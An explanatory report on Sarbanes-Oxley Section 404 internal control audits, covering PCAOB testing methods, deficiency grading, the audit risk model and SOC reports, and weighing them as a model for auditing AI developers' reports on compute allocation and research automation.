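# Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 internal control audits as a template for AI developer reporting

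## What is Section 404, and why compare it with AI developers' reports?

Section 404 is part of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which the U.S. Congress passed after a run of accounting scandals. It covers the procedures a public company uses to produce its financial reports. Each year the company's managers must assess whether those procedures work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must test them and publish an opinion. The same auditor also gives an opinion on the financial figures themselves, as auditors did for decades before the Act. People looking for ways to check what AI developers report about themselves are interested in this arrangement because it lets outsiders vouch for how a company keeps its records as well as for the figures it publishes.

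### Audits, attestation and assurance

Financial statements are a company's published accounts: a balance sheet of what it owns and owes, an income statement of what it earned and spent, and a cash flow statement. Managers prepare them, and managers whose pay and jobs depend on good results have a reason to make the accounts look better than they should. Investors and lenders rely on the statements without seeing the underlying contracts, invoices and bank records, so the statements are audited. The Act defines an audit as an examination of the statements by an independent public accounting firm, under official rules, "for the purpose of expressing an opinion on such statements". To reach that opinion, the auditor confirms a balance with the bank, attends the stock count at a warehouse, traces a sample of recorded sales back to signed contracts and delivery notes, and questions management's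 estimates, such as how many customers will never pay.

An audit of accounts is one kind of attestation, which is an independent practitioner's report on something that someone else is responsible for, measured against stated criteria. Suppose a company's managers value its inventory at $40 million. The practitioner collects evidence and reports on that claim, but the managers remain responsible for it. A bank then decides whether to lend against the inventory. Practitioners also attest to other subjects, such as companies' greenhouse gas emissions and cloud providers' security controls.

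The criteria are the published rules or framework against which the practitioner judges the claim, and an attestation is of little use without them. Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription for $3 million at the start of December. It could count the whole $3 million as this year's revenue, or only the first month's share, about $83,000. Two honest accountants might agree on the facts of the contract and still disagree about which figure to report, so more evidence would not help them. US accounting rules, known as generally accepted accounting principles, require the company to spread the revenue over the three years. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit body, sets those rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets, recognizes them as authoritative. *Financial Assurance* (2024),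 a chapter by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, describes this division of labor and discusses financial auditing as a possible model for AI.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, explains in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that auditors seek reasonable assurance about whether financial statements are free from material misstatement, whether through error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but not certainty. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. Auditors can't be certain because they test samples, many figures rest on estimates about the future, and employees who collude can forge the documents auditors examine. Statements that receive a clean opinion can therefore still contain small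 errors, and some large ones that were deliberately hidden.

### Enron, WorldCom and the 2002 Act

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits and kept large debts off its balance sheet by placing them in separate entities. WorldCom, a telephone company, disclosed in June 2002 that it had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which greatly inflated its reported profits. It filed for bankruptcy the next month. GAO recounts that these and other failures hurt thousands of shareholders and employees.

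Arthur Andersen had audited the published accounts of both companies, so the problem involved the audits as well as dishonest managers. In April 2002 the House Committee on Financial Services recorded concerns about "the role of auditors in approving corporate financial statements", in a report that NTIA quotes. The Act became law on 30 July 2002. Some of its provisions respond to particular scandals. For instance, Congress ordered the SEC to study off-balance-sheet transactions and GAO to find out whether investment banks had helped Enron obscure its true condition.

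Congress put auditors under a new supervisor and extended their work at public companies from the accounts to the procedures behind them. In a comment to NTIA, the accounting firm PwC described this as part of a longer pattern, in which the stock market crash of 1929 led to the first reporting and audit requirements for public companies, and the corporate collapses of the early 2000s led to the duty to report on internal controls.

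The new supervisor was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Until then, the accounting profession had written its own auditing standards, and firms had reviewed one another's work. The PCAOB now registers the firms that audit public companies, sets the standards they must follow, inspects their work, and can investigate and punish them. It is a nonprofit corporation and, by law, not a government agency, although the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. To protect its independence, the U.S. Congress required all five members to serve full time and barred them from sharing in an accounting firm's profits. Exactly two must be present or former certified public accountants, so accountants can never form a majority. The Board is funded largely by a fee on public companies in proportion to their market value, and brokers and dealers pay a share. A company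 still pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial interest in keeping the client, and the PCAOB's inspections help counteract that interest.

### What Section 404 requires

In Section 404(a), Congress instructed the SEC to write rules requiring every annual report to include an internal control report. In it, management must state that it is responsible for establishing and maintaining "an adequate internal control structure" and procedures, and must assess how effective they were at the end of the fiscal year. The SEC adopted the rules in 2003.

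This assessment covers internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the procedures that give reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are reliable. A single control is often routine. For example, a clerk compares the company's cash ledger with the bank's statement every month. A second manager approves any large manual change to the accounts. The software does not allow the same person to both add a supplier and pay it. Each control either prevents an error in a record or finds it in time.

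Accounting principles do not provide criteria for judging a company's controls, so most companies use a framework that the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), a group of accounting and finance associations, developed in the early 1990s. PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* explains that the framework covers controls over operations, legal compliance and financial reporting. Section 404 concerns only financial reporting, so managers could correctly report that a company's ICFR was effective even if its controls over factory safety were poor.

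The assessment is nearly pass or fail. GAO notes that management cannot conclude that the company's ICFR is effective if even one material weakness exists at the end of the year. A material weakness is a control deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going uncaught. It can exist even if no misstatement has occurred. For example, if nobody has compared the cash ledger with the bank's statement all year, that may be a material weakness even if the cash figure is correct.

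Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits a company's financial statements to also "attest to, and report on, the assessment made by the management". The firm must follow the PCAOB's standards, and the attestation may not be "the subject of a separate engagement", so a company cannot hire one firm to audit its accounts and another to audit its controls. The PCAOB calls the combined work an integrated audit, although the auditor may publish its two opinions in one report or two.

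According to GAO, the auditor tests the controls, evaluates any deficiencies, and gives an opinion on whether the controls were effective at the end of the year. This is more direct than the literal wording of subsection (b), which has the auditor evaluate management's assessment. The PCAOB adopted its first standard for this work in 2004 and replaced it in 2007, partly to remove procedures it considered unnecessary. The U.S. Congress also wrote a wider definition of an audit into the part of the Act that governs the PCAOB, covering an examination of a company's "procedures" and "controls" as well as its financial statements.

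Sections 302 and 906 require the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify the company's periodic reports. Under the U.S. Code's *Securities and commodities fraud* provisions, an officer who knowingly certifies a false report under Section 906 faces up to ten years in prison, and one who does so willfully faces up to twenty.

### Who must comply

Almost every public company must comply with Section 404(a). The main exceptions are registered investment companies, such as mutual funds, and issuers of asset-backed securities. Section 404(b) applies to fewer companies. Whether it covers a company depends mainly on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. A founder's stake does not count. The SEC uses public float and annual revenue to sort companies into filer categories. The thresholds below come from an SEC staff guide to filer status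 and a GAO summary.

| Category | Public float | Annual revenue | Management's assessment, 404(a) | Auditor's attestation, 404(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated filer | Less than $75 million | Any | Yes | No |
| Non-accelerated filer with low revenue | $75 million to less than $700 million | Less than $100 million | Yes | No |
| Accelerated filer | $75 million to less than $700 million | $100 million or more | Yes | Yes, unless an emerging growth company |
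| Large accelerated filer | $700 million or more | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Emerging growth company | No separate test | Less than $1.235 billion | Yes | No |

Because of the revenue test, a biotechnology firm with a float of $600 million and $20 million in sales does not need an attestation, but a restaurant chain with the same float and $300 million in sales does, unless it is an emerging growth company. A company can keep that status for up to five fiscal years after its first public offering, but loses it early if its revenue reaches $1.235 billion, if it issues more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt within three years, or if it becomes a large accelerated filer.

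A company can't become an accelerated or large accelerated filer until it has been reporting to the SEC for at least twelve months and has filed one annual report, so even a very large company can spend its first year on the stock market without an auditor's opinion on its controls. The thresholds for leaving these categories are lower than those for entering them, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). A large accelerated filer keeps that status until its float falls below $560 million, and a company that entered either category because of its float generally stays in one or the other until its float drops below $60 million.

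These thresholds may change. In May 2026 the SEC proposed limiting the attestation requirement to companies with a float of at least $2 billion, and *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) summarizes the plan. Either way, Section 404 applies only to companies that file annual reports with the SEC, so a private company that files none has no duty under it, however large it is.

### Why compare it with AI developers' reports?

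Outsiders want figures from AI developers that financial statements don't contain. One is compute allocation, which is how a developer divides its computing capacity among uses such as training, experiments, internal AI agents and serving customers. Another is research automation, the extent to which AI systems carry out AI research and development. Both are relevant to how quickly a developer's systems might improve and how far people still direct the work. If a developer moved much of its capacity from customers to internal research agents, a government might want to know well before the results appeared in a product. But a figure that only the developer has compiled is hard to trust, because the developer chooses the definition and the period, and outsiders cannot see the records. The developer may also benefit from a high figure when seeking investment and a low one when dealing with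 regulators. Even without dishonesty, the three-year software subscription can yield two very different revenue figures from the same facts, and a claim that AI did a given share of a research project leaves far more room for choice.

Shareholders have a similar problem with company accounts, and some people have already suggested applying the same solution to AI. One idea that NTIA drew from public comments would require public companies in AI to assess their internal controls over risk management, documentation and disclosure each year, with auditors attesting to the assessment. PwC, which sells audits and would stand to gain, told the agency to treat financial reporting as the "gold standard". For compute allocation and research automation, the question is whether outsiders could more feasibly audit how a developer records these things than audit the resulting figures. An auditor who examined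 the recording process might not have to recalculate every number or rule on every disputed case. But Congress added the controls audit to an existing audit of the figures, which rested on settled accounting principles, and AI developers' figures have no comparable foundation. The answer may also differ between the two subjects, because a developer can largely count the computing capacity it uses, whereas the share of research that AI performs is largely a matter of judgment.

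## How does an auditor test a company's controls?

Auditors who attest to a company's controls follow the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which the Board adopted in 2007 as Auditing Standard No. 5. They start from the financial statements, work out where a material misstatement could arise, identify the controls that should prevent or catch it, and test those controls. They need reasonable assurance about whether any material weakness existed on the last day of the company's fiscal year.

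As an example, an invented company sells software subscriptions and reports revenue of $400 million a year. Its auditor treats an error of $4 million as material. The company keeps contracts and invoices in a billing system, which sends its totals every night to a separate program, the general ledger. The ledger is the master record from which the company prepares its financial statements. Early each month, the company does a revenue reconciliation, in which an accountant compares the previous month's revenue in the two systems. If the totals differ by more than $10,000, she finds out why and corrects the ledger. The chief accountant then reviews and signs her work.

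### The COSO framework as criteria

The auditor must judge controls by the same framework that management used in its own assessment. SEC rules require a recognized framework from a body that followed due process, including circulating the framework for public comment. COSO's framework qualifies, and the PCAOB also names a British one, the Turnbull Report.

The current version, COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* (2013), keeps the five components of the original. The control environment is the company's general attitude toward controls, including how seriously directors and senior managers take them. Risk assessment means identifying what could go wrong, such as a new type of contract that the billing system can't handle. Control activities are the individual checks and approvals, including the monthly revenue reconciliation. Information and communication concerns whether people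 receive the information they need to do those checks. For example, sales staff should tell the accountants about unusual contract terms. Monitoring activities are the company's own reviews of whether its controls still work.

COSO divides the components into seventeen principles and considers them suitable for any organization. KPMG, in *The COSO 2013 Framework* (2017), lists five for the control environment: commitment to integrity and ethical values, a board independent of management that oversees the controls, clear reporting lines, competent staff, and accountability for each person's part in the controls. COSO counts a system as effective only if each component and each relevant principle is present in its design and functioning in practice.

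COSO's principles are general. They don't require a software company to reconcile its revenue every month, or specify how large a difference the accountant may ignore. Two companies can satisfy the same principle with different controls, so the auditor has to judge whether each company's controls are good enough. COSO has published more specific guidance on some subjects, including generative AI in 2026, but auditors still have to make that judgment. They can do so fairly consistently for financial reporting because accounting principles define what a correct revenue figure is, so auditors know which errors the controls have to catch.

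### From the accounts to the controls

The PCAOB calls its method a top-down approach. The auditor first considers the risks to the financial statements as a whole, then the controls that operate across the company, then individual accounts, and finally particular controls such as the reconciliation. The auditor gives more attention to areas with a higher risk of a material weakness, and can ignore a control if its failure could not plausibly lead to a material misstatement.

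Entity-level controls operate across a company and vary in precision. A code of ethics may discourage employees from inventing sales, but it will not catch a particular invented sale. Internal auditors who visit the billing department each quarter may notice if staff stop doing their checks, and these visits could let the outside auditor test those checks less. A few entity-level controls are precise enough to address a risk on their own, so the auditor does not need to test other controls for that risk.

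Suppose the software company's finance chief compares each month's revenue with the forecast and investigates any gap of more than 10%, or about $3.3 million. An error of $2 million a month would go unnoticed and total $24 million over the year, six times the material amount. The review is useful, but it can't replace the reconciliation.

The PCAOB requires the auditor to evaluate two entity-level matters at every company. One is the control environment, including whether the board or its audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts and the auditor) understands and does its job. The other is the period-end process, in which staff enter final totals in the ledger, make adjustments and draft the financial statements. Much of this work happens after the year ends, so the auditor usually tests it then.

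The auditor also looks for controls against fraud, because the PCAOB considers controls more likely to miss fraud than honest mistakes. A senior manager may be able to override a control by telling an employee to skip it. At the software company, the auditor would check who can add revenue to the ledger by hand on the last night of December and who reviews those entries.

The auditor next identifies the significant accounts, which are those that could contain a material misstatement. The auditor considers each account's size and complexity, how much judgment it involves, and how open it is to fraud. For each significant account, the auditor identifies the relevant assertions, which are the claims the company implicitly makes by publishing the figure, and asks "what could go wrong?" The PCAOB lists five kinds of assertion, which might apply to the software company's revenue as follows.

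| Assertion | What the company claims | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The recorded sales happened | A salesperson enters a contract that no customer signed |
| Completeness | No sales are missing | The nightly transfer drops some invoices |
| Valuation or allocation | The amounts are correct and fall in the right period | An employee enters a three-year contract as a one-year contract |
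| Rights and obligations | The company is entitled to the payments | A customer has a private right to cancel that the accountants do not know about |
| Presentation and disclosure | The statements classify and describe revenue correctly | One-time consulting fees appear as subscription revenue |

At this stage the auditor assesses the risks as if the company had no controls. Otherwise, the auditor might dismiss a serious risk by assuming that a control works before anyone has tested it.

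### The walkthrough and the choice of controls

The auditor usually performs a walkthrough to learn how errors could arise. This means following one transaction from its beginning to the company's financial records, using the same documents and software that employees use. For example, the auditor might trace a single subscription from the signed contract through the billing system and the nightly transfer to the ledger. At each important point, the auditor asks employees what they are supposed to do, watches them work, looks at the paperwork and may repeat a check.

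The auditor also asks about situations beyond the one transaction, such as a failed transfer or a customer changing a contract halfway through the year. An employee might explain that the transfer sometimes drops invoices in foreign currencies. The reconciliation should catch the missing invoices, because the billing system will show more revenue than the ledger. But it won't catch a three-year contract that someone entered as a one-year contract, because both systems will contain the same wrong figure.

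The auditor therefore chooses the reconciliation to cover completeness, and looks for another control over the contract terms, such as a second employee comparing each new billing entry with the signed contract. The auditor has to test enough controls to cover each relevant assertion, but not every control the company has. If a regional manager reads a weekly sales report that might reveal missing invoices, the auditor can skip testing that review, because the reconciliation already covers the risk.

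### Testing design and operation

The auditor tests both the design and the operation of each chosen control. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect material misstatements when competent people with the necessary authority perform it as prescribed. A reconciliation that uses the wrong data fails this test even if employees perform it as prescribed. The control operates effectively if people with that competence and authority actually perform it as prescribed, so a well-designed reconciliation that nobody carries out fails the operating test.

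For the software company, the auditor might first check whether the $10,000 threshold is low enough. If the accountant ignored a difference just below it every month, the net error over the year would be at most about $120,000, far below the material amount of $4 million. The auditor would also check that the billing report includes every invoice, that the accountant can't edit the report before comparing, and that she doesn't enter the revenue herself. A walkthrough that covers these points is usually enough to judge the control's design.

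Testing whether a control works in practice takes more evidence. The PCAOB ranks four methods from weakest to strongest: asking employees about the control, watching them perform it, inspecting the documents it produces, and performing it again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. At the software company, the auditor would interview the accountant, watch her complete one month's reconciliation, inspect the signed reconciliations for other months, and redo a few of them from the original reports.

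The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which AS 2201 replaced, includes a worked example much like this. The auditor of an imaginary company tests a monthly reconciliation between customers' unpaid balances and the ledger. After questioning and watching the employee responsible, the auditor repeats parts of the May and July reconciliations. The only unmatched item each time is cash that arrived the day before, and the auditor confirms that it cleared on the next business day. The auditor then scans the rest of the year's reconciliations to check that the employee did them on time, and concludes that the control works after testing only two months in detail.

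Inspecting documents has limits too. In another of the PCAOB's examples, a clerk initials each supplier's invoice after matching it to the order and the delivery record. The initials don't prove that the clerk looked carefully, or at all, so the auditor repeats the matching.

Employees perform that check many times a year, and the auditor tests a sample of 25 payments. If the auditor chooses the payments at random and finds no failures, the control's failure rate could still be as high as about 8.8%, at 90% confidence. A control that failed that often would pass such a test one time in ten. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor picks items haphazardly, meaning without a system, rather than at random, so this calculation is only a guide.

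If the auditor in the example had found one failure, they would have looked for its cause and tested more items. After a second failure, they would have rejected the control. *Examples of Circumstances That May Be Deficiencies, Significant Deficiencies, or Material Weaknesses*, from the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer, explains that if the auditor planned the sample assuming no failures, even one means the test has not provided the desired confidence. With one failure in 25, the 8.8% rises to about 14.7%. Even so, the PCAOB does not require perfection, and an auditor can accept a control that occasionally fails.

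Software controls need fewer tests because a program handles identical cases the same way unless someone changes it. In another PCAOB example, the auditor tries to record a delivery without a purchase order, process the same invoice twice, and pay a supplier that isn't on the approved list. The system blocks each attempt, and one attempt of each kind is enough. But the auditor must also test the controls over who can change the program and its data. If those controls work and the program has not changed, the auditor may rely on the earlier test in later years, though not indefinitely.

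Internal auditors and other employees may supply some of the evidence if they are competent and objective, but the auditor should do more of the work on high-risk controls. If an outside firm processes some of the company's transactions, that firm's auditor may have issued a report on the firm's controls. The company's auditor can use this report after checking the controls covered, the period tested, and the results.

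### The year-end date

The auditor's opinion on controls applies to a single day, such as 31 December. No one could test hundreds of controls in a day, so the auditor does much of the work earlier and then updates it. If the auditor tests the reconciliation in July, the update may involve asking whether the procedure has changed and looking at the later reconciliations. The auditor does more updating work when the control is riskier or the gap before year-end is longer.

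Because the opinion applies to a single date, a company whose control failed for part of the year can still receive a clean opinion if it repairs the control early enough for the auditor to test it. Suppose the software company's accountant leaves in March and nobody reconciles revenue until her replacement starts in June. By the end of December, the replacement has done the job for half a year, which gives the auditor plenty to test. If the replacement starts in mid-December instead, she won't complete her first reconciliation until January, and the auditor has no evidence that the control was working at year-end.

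### Grading deficiencies

The auditor grades each problem by how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be. The PCAOB defines three terms for these grades.

| Term | Definition | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Control deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not allow employees to prevent or detect misstatements in time | Tells management in writing |
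| Significant deficiency | One or more deficiencies, less severe than a material weakness but important enough for those overseeing financial reporting to know about | Also tells the audit committee in writing |
| Material weakness | One or more deficiencies that leave a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected in time | Also gives an adverse opinion on the controls |

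"Reasonable possibility" covers anything accountants would call either reasonably possible or probable. The auditor doesn't have to express the likelihood as a percentage, so two auditors could disagree about a borderline case.

Suppose the software company's accountant leaves in September and the job is still vacant at the end of the year. The reconciliation is well designed, but nobody is doing it. The auditor will probably not find a material weakness if the nightly transfer has never dropped more than $50,000 of invoices in a month and the finance department also compares revenue with the number of active subscribers closely enough to catch a $1 million error. This comparison is a compensating control, which reduces the severity of a deficiency if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement. But if the transfer has sometimes dropped $3 million of invoices in a month and no other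 control would reveal it, the vacancy is a material weakness, because two such months would exceed the material amount of $4 million.

It would be a material weakness even if the transfer happened to work perfectly from September to December, because the PCAOB bases severity on the errors the controls could miss. For the same reason, an auditor who finds no errors in the accounts can't infer that the controls work, and must test the controls directly.

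Another appendix to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* shows how the same failure can receive different grades. In two cases, a company falls behind in reconciling transactions between its own business units. One company has small, routine transactions and investigates large differences every month, so the auditor finds a significant deficiency. The other has transactions that are often material, frequent large differences and no other check, so the auditor finds a material weakness. In a third case, the same people have too much control over a computer system, some transactions are recorded badly and reconciliations are late. Each problem alone is only a significant deficiency, but together they are a material weakness because they affect the same accounts.

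Strong signs of a material weakness include fraud of any size by senior management, a restatement to correct a material error, a material misstatement that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed, and ineffective oversight by the audit committee. The SEC and the PCAOB treat these as indicators rather than automatic proof, so the auditor still has to decide whether a material weakness exists.

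### The form of the opinion

In a clean report, the auditor states that the company "maintained, in all material respects, effective internal control over financial reporting" on the year-end date, and names the framework, usually COSO's. If even one material weakness exists, the auditor must give an adverse opinion, meaning that the controls were not effective. A company with one weakness in revenue gets the same opinion as a company with ten across its accounts, so investors have to read the details.

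An adverse report must define the term "material weakness" and identify the one the auditor found. If management left it out of its own assessment, the auditor must say so and describe the weakness and its actual and potential effects on the company's financial statements. If the company prevents the auditor from doing necessary work, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

Significant deficiencies don't make the opinion adverse, and the auditor reports them privately to the audit committee. The PCAOB doesn't require auditors to search for problems less severe than a material weakness, and auditors should not claim that they found none. Every report includes a warning that controls can miss misstatements and may deteriorate after year-end.

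### What changed in 2007

Under Auditing Standard No. 2, the auditor gave one opinion on management's assessment of the company's controls and another on the controls themselves. In *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), the PCAOB explained that controls audits had improved financial reporting but had cost more than expected. Since then, the auditor has given only the opinion on the controls.

Some companies and professional bodies thought the regulators had kept the wrong audit opinion. They argued that Section 404(b) refers to management's assessment, and that auditors who test the controls directly repeat work management has already done. The SEC replied in its *Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) that an auditor who only evaluated management's work might not have enough evidence to know whether management's conclusion was correct. This seems right for the software company.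 Management's file could contain twelve signed reconciliations, and only someone who repeated a few of them would discover that the chief accountant had been signing without reading. The SEC also feared that having auditors evaluate management's process would discourage managers from using their own judgment and increase costs.

The PCAOB also stopped requiring auditors to evaluate management's process for assessing its controls, or to cover a large portion of a company's operations regardless of risk. It let them use what they had learned in earlier years and rely more on other people's work. Auditing Standard No. 2 had required a walkthrough for each major class of transactions, and the PCAOB thought some auditors were doing walkthroughs to satisfy the rule without learning much. It now requires auditors to understand how transactions flow and where misstatements could arise, and lets them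 use a method other than a walkthrough if it works as well.

The central definition, that of a material weakness, was also reworded. In the PCAOB's earlier standard, a material weakness involved "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement going uncaught. It now involves a "reasonable possibility". Accounting rules on uncertain losses divide likelihoods into remote, reasonably possible and probable, so "more than remote" already meant at least reasonably possible, and on paper the threshold did not change.

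These changes left more to the auditor's judgment, but two groups that commented on the plan doubted that auditors would exercise it. An auditor who tests less may have to defend that choice to a PCAOB inspector, so extra testing can seem safer. The groups asked the PCAOB to adjust its inspections to match the new standard, and the SEC directed its staff to examine whether the inspections were encouraging auditors to change how they worked.

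## What does an opinion on controls say about the numbers?

An auditor who gives a clean opinion on a company's controls has concluded that they are good enough to catch material errors. That is a reason to trust the company's figures, but they can still be wrong, and a company with poor controls can still report correct figures. The auditor therefore has to examine the figures themselves to find out whether they are right.

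### The two opinions compared

The PCAOB publishes an example report for a company that earns clean opinions on both its financial statements and its internal controls. In it, the auditor states that the financial statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, results and cash flows under US accounting principles. The auditor gives the opinion on the controls in the next sentence.

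| | Figures audit | Controls audit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The published financial statements and their notes | The procedures that produce them |
| Criteria | Accounting principles | A control framework, usually COSO's |
| Time covered | Whole fiscal years, three of them in the model report | The last day of the latest fiscal year |
| Main obstacle to a clean opinion | A material misstatement that the company does not correct | A single material weakness |

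The auditor uses the same materiality threshold for the figures and the controls, and concentrates on the same significant accounts in both audits. For the software company from the previous section, that threshold is $4 million, so the auditor checks the figures for errors of that size and the controls for gaps that could let such an error through.

Neither opinion covers the whole annual report. The PCAOB's definition of financial statements excludes management's discussion and analysis, where managers explain the results. If the software company's managers write there that customers renewed 94% of their subscriptions, neither opinion covers that figure or the controls behind it.

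### Four combinations of controls and figures

Controls may be sound or weak, and figures may be right or wrong. All four combinations could occur at the software company.

| | Figures right | Figures materially wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound controls** | The accountant reconciles revenue every month and corrects the small differences she finds | A salesperson and a customer secretly agree that the customer need not pay for $6 million of recorded subscriptions, and all the paperwork matches |
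| **Weak controls** | The accountant leaves in September and nobody reconciles revenue, but the nightly transfer happens to work perfectly | Nobody reconciles revenue, the transfer drops $3 million of invoices in each of two months, and published revenue is $6 million too low |

When a company's controls are weak but its figures are right, the auditor gives an adverse opinion on the controls and usually a clean one on the figures. This can happen even if a figure was wrong at first, because the company can correct it in January before publishing it, but can't go back and perform a control it neglected in December. The auditor must decide whether the adverse opinion on the controls affects the opinion on the figures, and disclose the conclusion.

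Cases where the controls were sound but the figures were wrong are harder to observe. A restatement that corrects a material error is itself a sign of a material weakness, so managers and auditors may then decide that the controls were weak all along. GAO examined a sample of 100 restatements and found that 67 companies cited ineffective controls and material weaknesses, while 33 did not. Some of the 33 may have had sound controls that failed to catch an error, and others may have judged their controls too generously.

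### The audit risk model

Auditors use a simple model to decide how far good controls can reduce their work on the figures. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the financial statements contain a material misstatement. The usual formula is:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

- Inherent risk is how likely an item is to contain a material misstatement before anyone considers the controls. It is higher for revenue from complicated contracts than for cash in a single bank account.
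- Control risk is the risk that the company's controls will not prevent such a misstatement or catch it in time.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own checks will miss it too.

Inherent risk and control risk depend on the company, so the auditor can only assess them. The auditor can change detection risk by doing more or fewer substantive procedures, which are direct checks on the figures, such as confirming a bank balance.

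Suppose the software company's auditor wants an audit risk of 5% for revenue and cautiously sets inherent risk at 100%. If the auditor doesn't rely on the controls, control risk is also 100%, and the allowable detection risk is 5% ÷ (100% × 100%) = 5%, so the direct checks may miss only one material misstatement in twenty. If tests of the controls justify reducing control risk to 40%, the allowable detection risk rises to 5% ÷ (100% × 40%) = 12.5%, and the checks may miss one in eight.

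An auditor who relies on a company's controls can check fewer invoices. Suppose a material misstatement would affect at least 2% of the invoices, and the auditor would recognize any wrong invoice in the sample. To keep the chance of missing them all below 5%, the auditor needs a random sample of 149 invoices. If relying on the controls lets the auditor accept a chance of up to 12.5%, 103 are enough. That is about 30% fewer invoices, although the auditor has to spend time testing the controls first.

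An appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, divides detection risk into the risk that a detailed check, such as the invoice sample, will miss a misstatement and the risk that the auditor's broader comparisons and other direct tests will miss it. For example, the auditor might multiply the number of subscribers by the average price and compare the result with reported revenue. If this comparison would miss half of all material misstatements, the auditor can accept a 25% risk that the invoice sample will miss one, instead of 12.5%, and 69 invoices are enough.

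These calculations are less exact than they look. An auditor sets control risk at 50% by judging that the controls would catch a material misstatement about half the time. The PCAOB warns that the model is not a formula containing every relevant factor. Multiplying the risks also treats them as independent, but fraud can make the controls and the auditor's tests fail together. A manager who has forged a contract to get past the company's controls will probably show the same contract to the auditor.

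The model also shows how much audit risk would remain if auditors tested controls but nobody checked the figures directly. Detection risk would be 100%. If inherent risk were also 100% and control risk were 40%, audit risk would be 40%, eight times the 5% target. To meet the target on their own, the controls would have to miss no more than one material misstatement in twenty. A clean opinion doesn't establish that controls are this reliable, because the threshold for a material weakness is a "reasonable possibility", which has no fixed percentage.

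### Why Section 404 combines the two audits

Section 404(b) requires an audit of a company's controls in addition to the audit of its financial statements. The PCAOB states that an auditor cannot audit a company's internal control over financial reporting without also auditing its financial statements, so the reports on both must carry the same date. Companies exempt from Section 404(b) have their financial statements audited without a separate opinion on their controls.

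The auditor must perform some direct checks on the figures for every relevant assertion, however good the controls look. In the sampling standard's examples, strong controls and broad comparisons can together make a detailed sample unnecessary, but the comparisons are themselves direct checks.

Each audit also supplies evidence for the other. If the software company's auditor discovers that nobody has been reconciling revenue, they may check more invoices. If they find a $5 million error in those invoices that reconciliation should have caught, that is strong evidence of a material weakness. An outsider who audited only how an AI developer kept its records, without checking the figures, would lack this second kind of evidence.

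The two audits also need evidence from different periods. A company that repairs a control by the summer can still receive a clean opinion on its controls at year-end. But in the audit of the figures, the auditor needs evidence that the control worked for the whole period in which they rely on it. If nobody reconciled the software company's revenue between March and June, the auditor would need other evidence for those months' revenue.

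An auditor may also decide not to rely on a company's controls at all when auditing its figures, particularly if the company is small. Checking most of a small company's large contracts may be quicker than gathering enough evidence about its controls. If the company is subject to Section 404(b), the auditor must still test the controls to give an opinion on them, but those tests then save little work on the figures.

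### SOC reports

Outside Section 404, accountants sometimes attest to a process without attesting to what it produces. The most common examples are System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main US body, developed these reports, and its *System and Organization Controls* presents them as a source of information for companies assessing the risks of outsourcing.

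Suppose a payroll firm calculates wages for 2,000 companies, including the software company. Each client's auditor might want to test the payroll firm's controls, but 2,000 separate visits would be wasteful. The payroll firm can instead hire one auditor to examine its controls, then send all its clients the auditor's report, called a SOC 1 report. It covers controls relevant to the clients' financial reporting. According to a comparison published by the Department of Labor (2022), its intended readers are the payroll firm's managers, the clients and the clients' auditors.

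A SOC 2 report covers controls over one or more of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A cloud provider might use one to show customers how it restricts access to their data. RSM, an accounting firm, says SOC 1 reports are restricted to readers who know enough to use them. A SOC 3 report is for the general public, and the provider can distribute it freely.

SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports come in two types. According to PKF O'Connor Davies, another accounting firm, the auditor in a Type 1 report assesses whether managers have described the system fairly and designed its controls suitably as of a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also assesses whether the controls worked throughout a period, such as six months. A payroll firm that introduced a well-designed approval procedure yesterday could receive a clean Type 1 report today, before anyone had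 used it. The PCAOB, which uses older names for the two types, tells auditors that a report without tests of operation provides no evidence that the controls work.

A SOC 1 report does not cover whether a particular client's wages are right. Suppose the software company forgets to tell the payroll firm that ten employees have left. The payroll firm may follow its procedures perfectly and still pay all ten. The auditor of a SOC 1 report may therefore state that the payroll firm's controls achieve their purpose only when combined with certain controls at the client. The client's auditor must then check that the client has those controls.

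Auditors therefore treat a SOC 1 report as one piece of evidence. They ask about the reputation, competence and independence of the accountant who wrote it. If the report covers a period that ends well before the client's year-end, they ask what has changed since and may seek more evidence. They can't mention the report in their own opinion on the client's controls, so they can't shift responsibility to the other accountant. Someone still audits the client's wage expense, so a SOC 1 report is part of a chain that ends in an audit of the figures.

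No audit of figures follows a SOC 2 report. The auditor does not certify that customers' data is safe, and a cloud provider whose controls were suitable and worked all year can still lose data to a new kind of attack. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, told customers that a SOC 2 report helps them assess risk but does not relieve them of responsibility for that risk. When SOC 2 reports were new, the magazine also described them as an opportunity for accountants to expand their attestation services.

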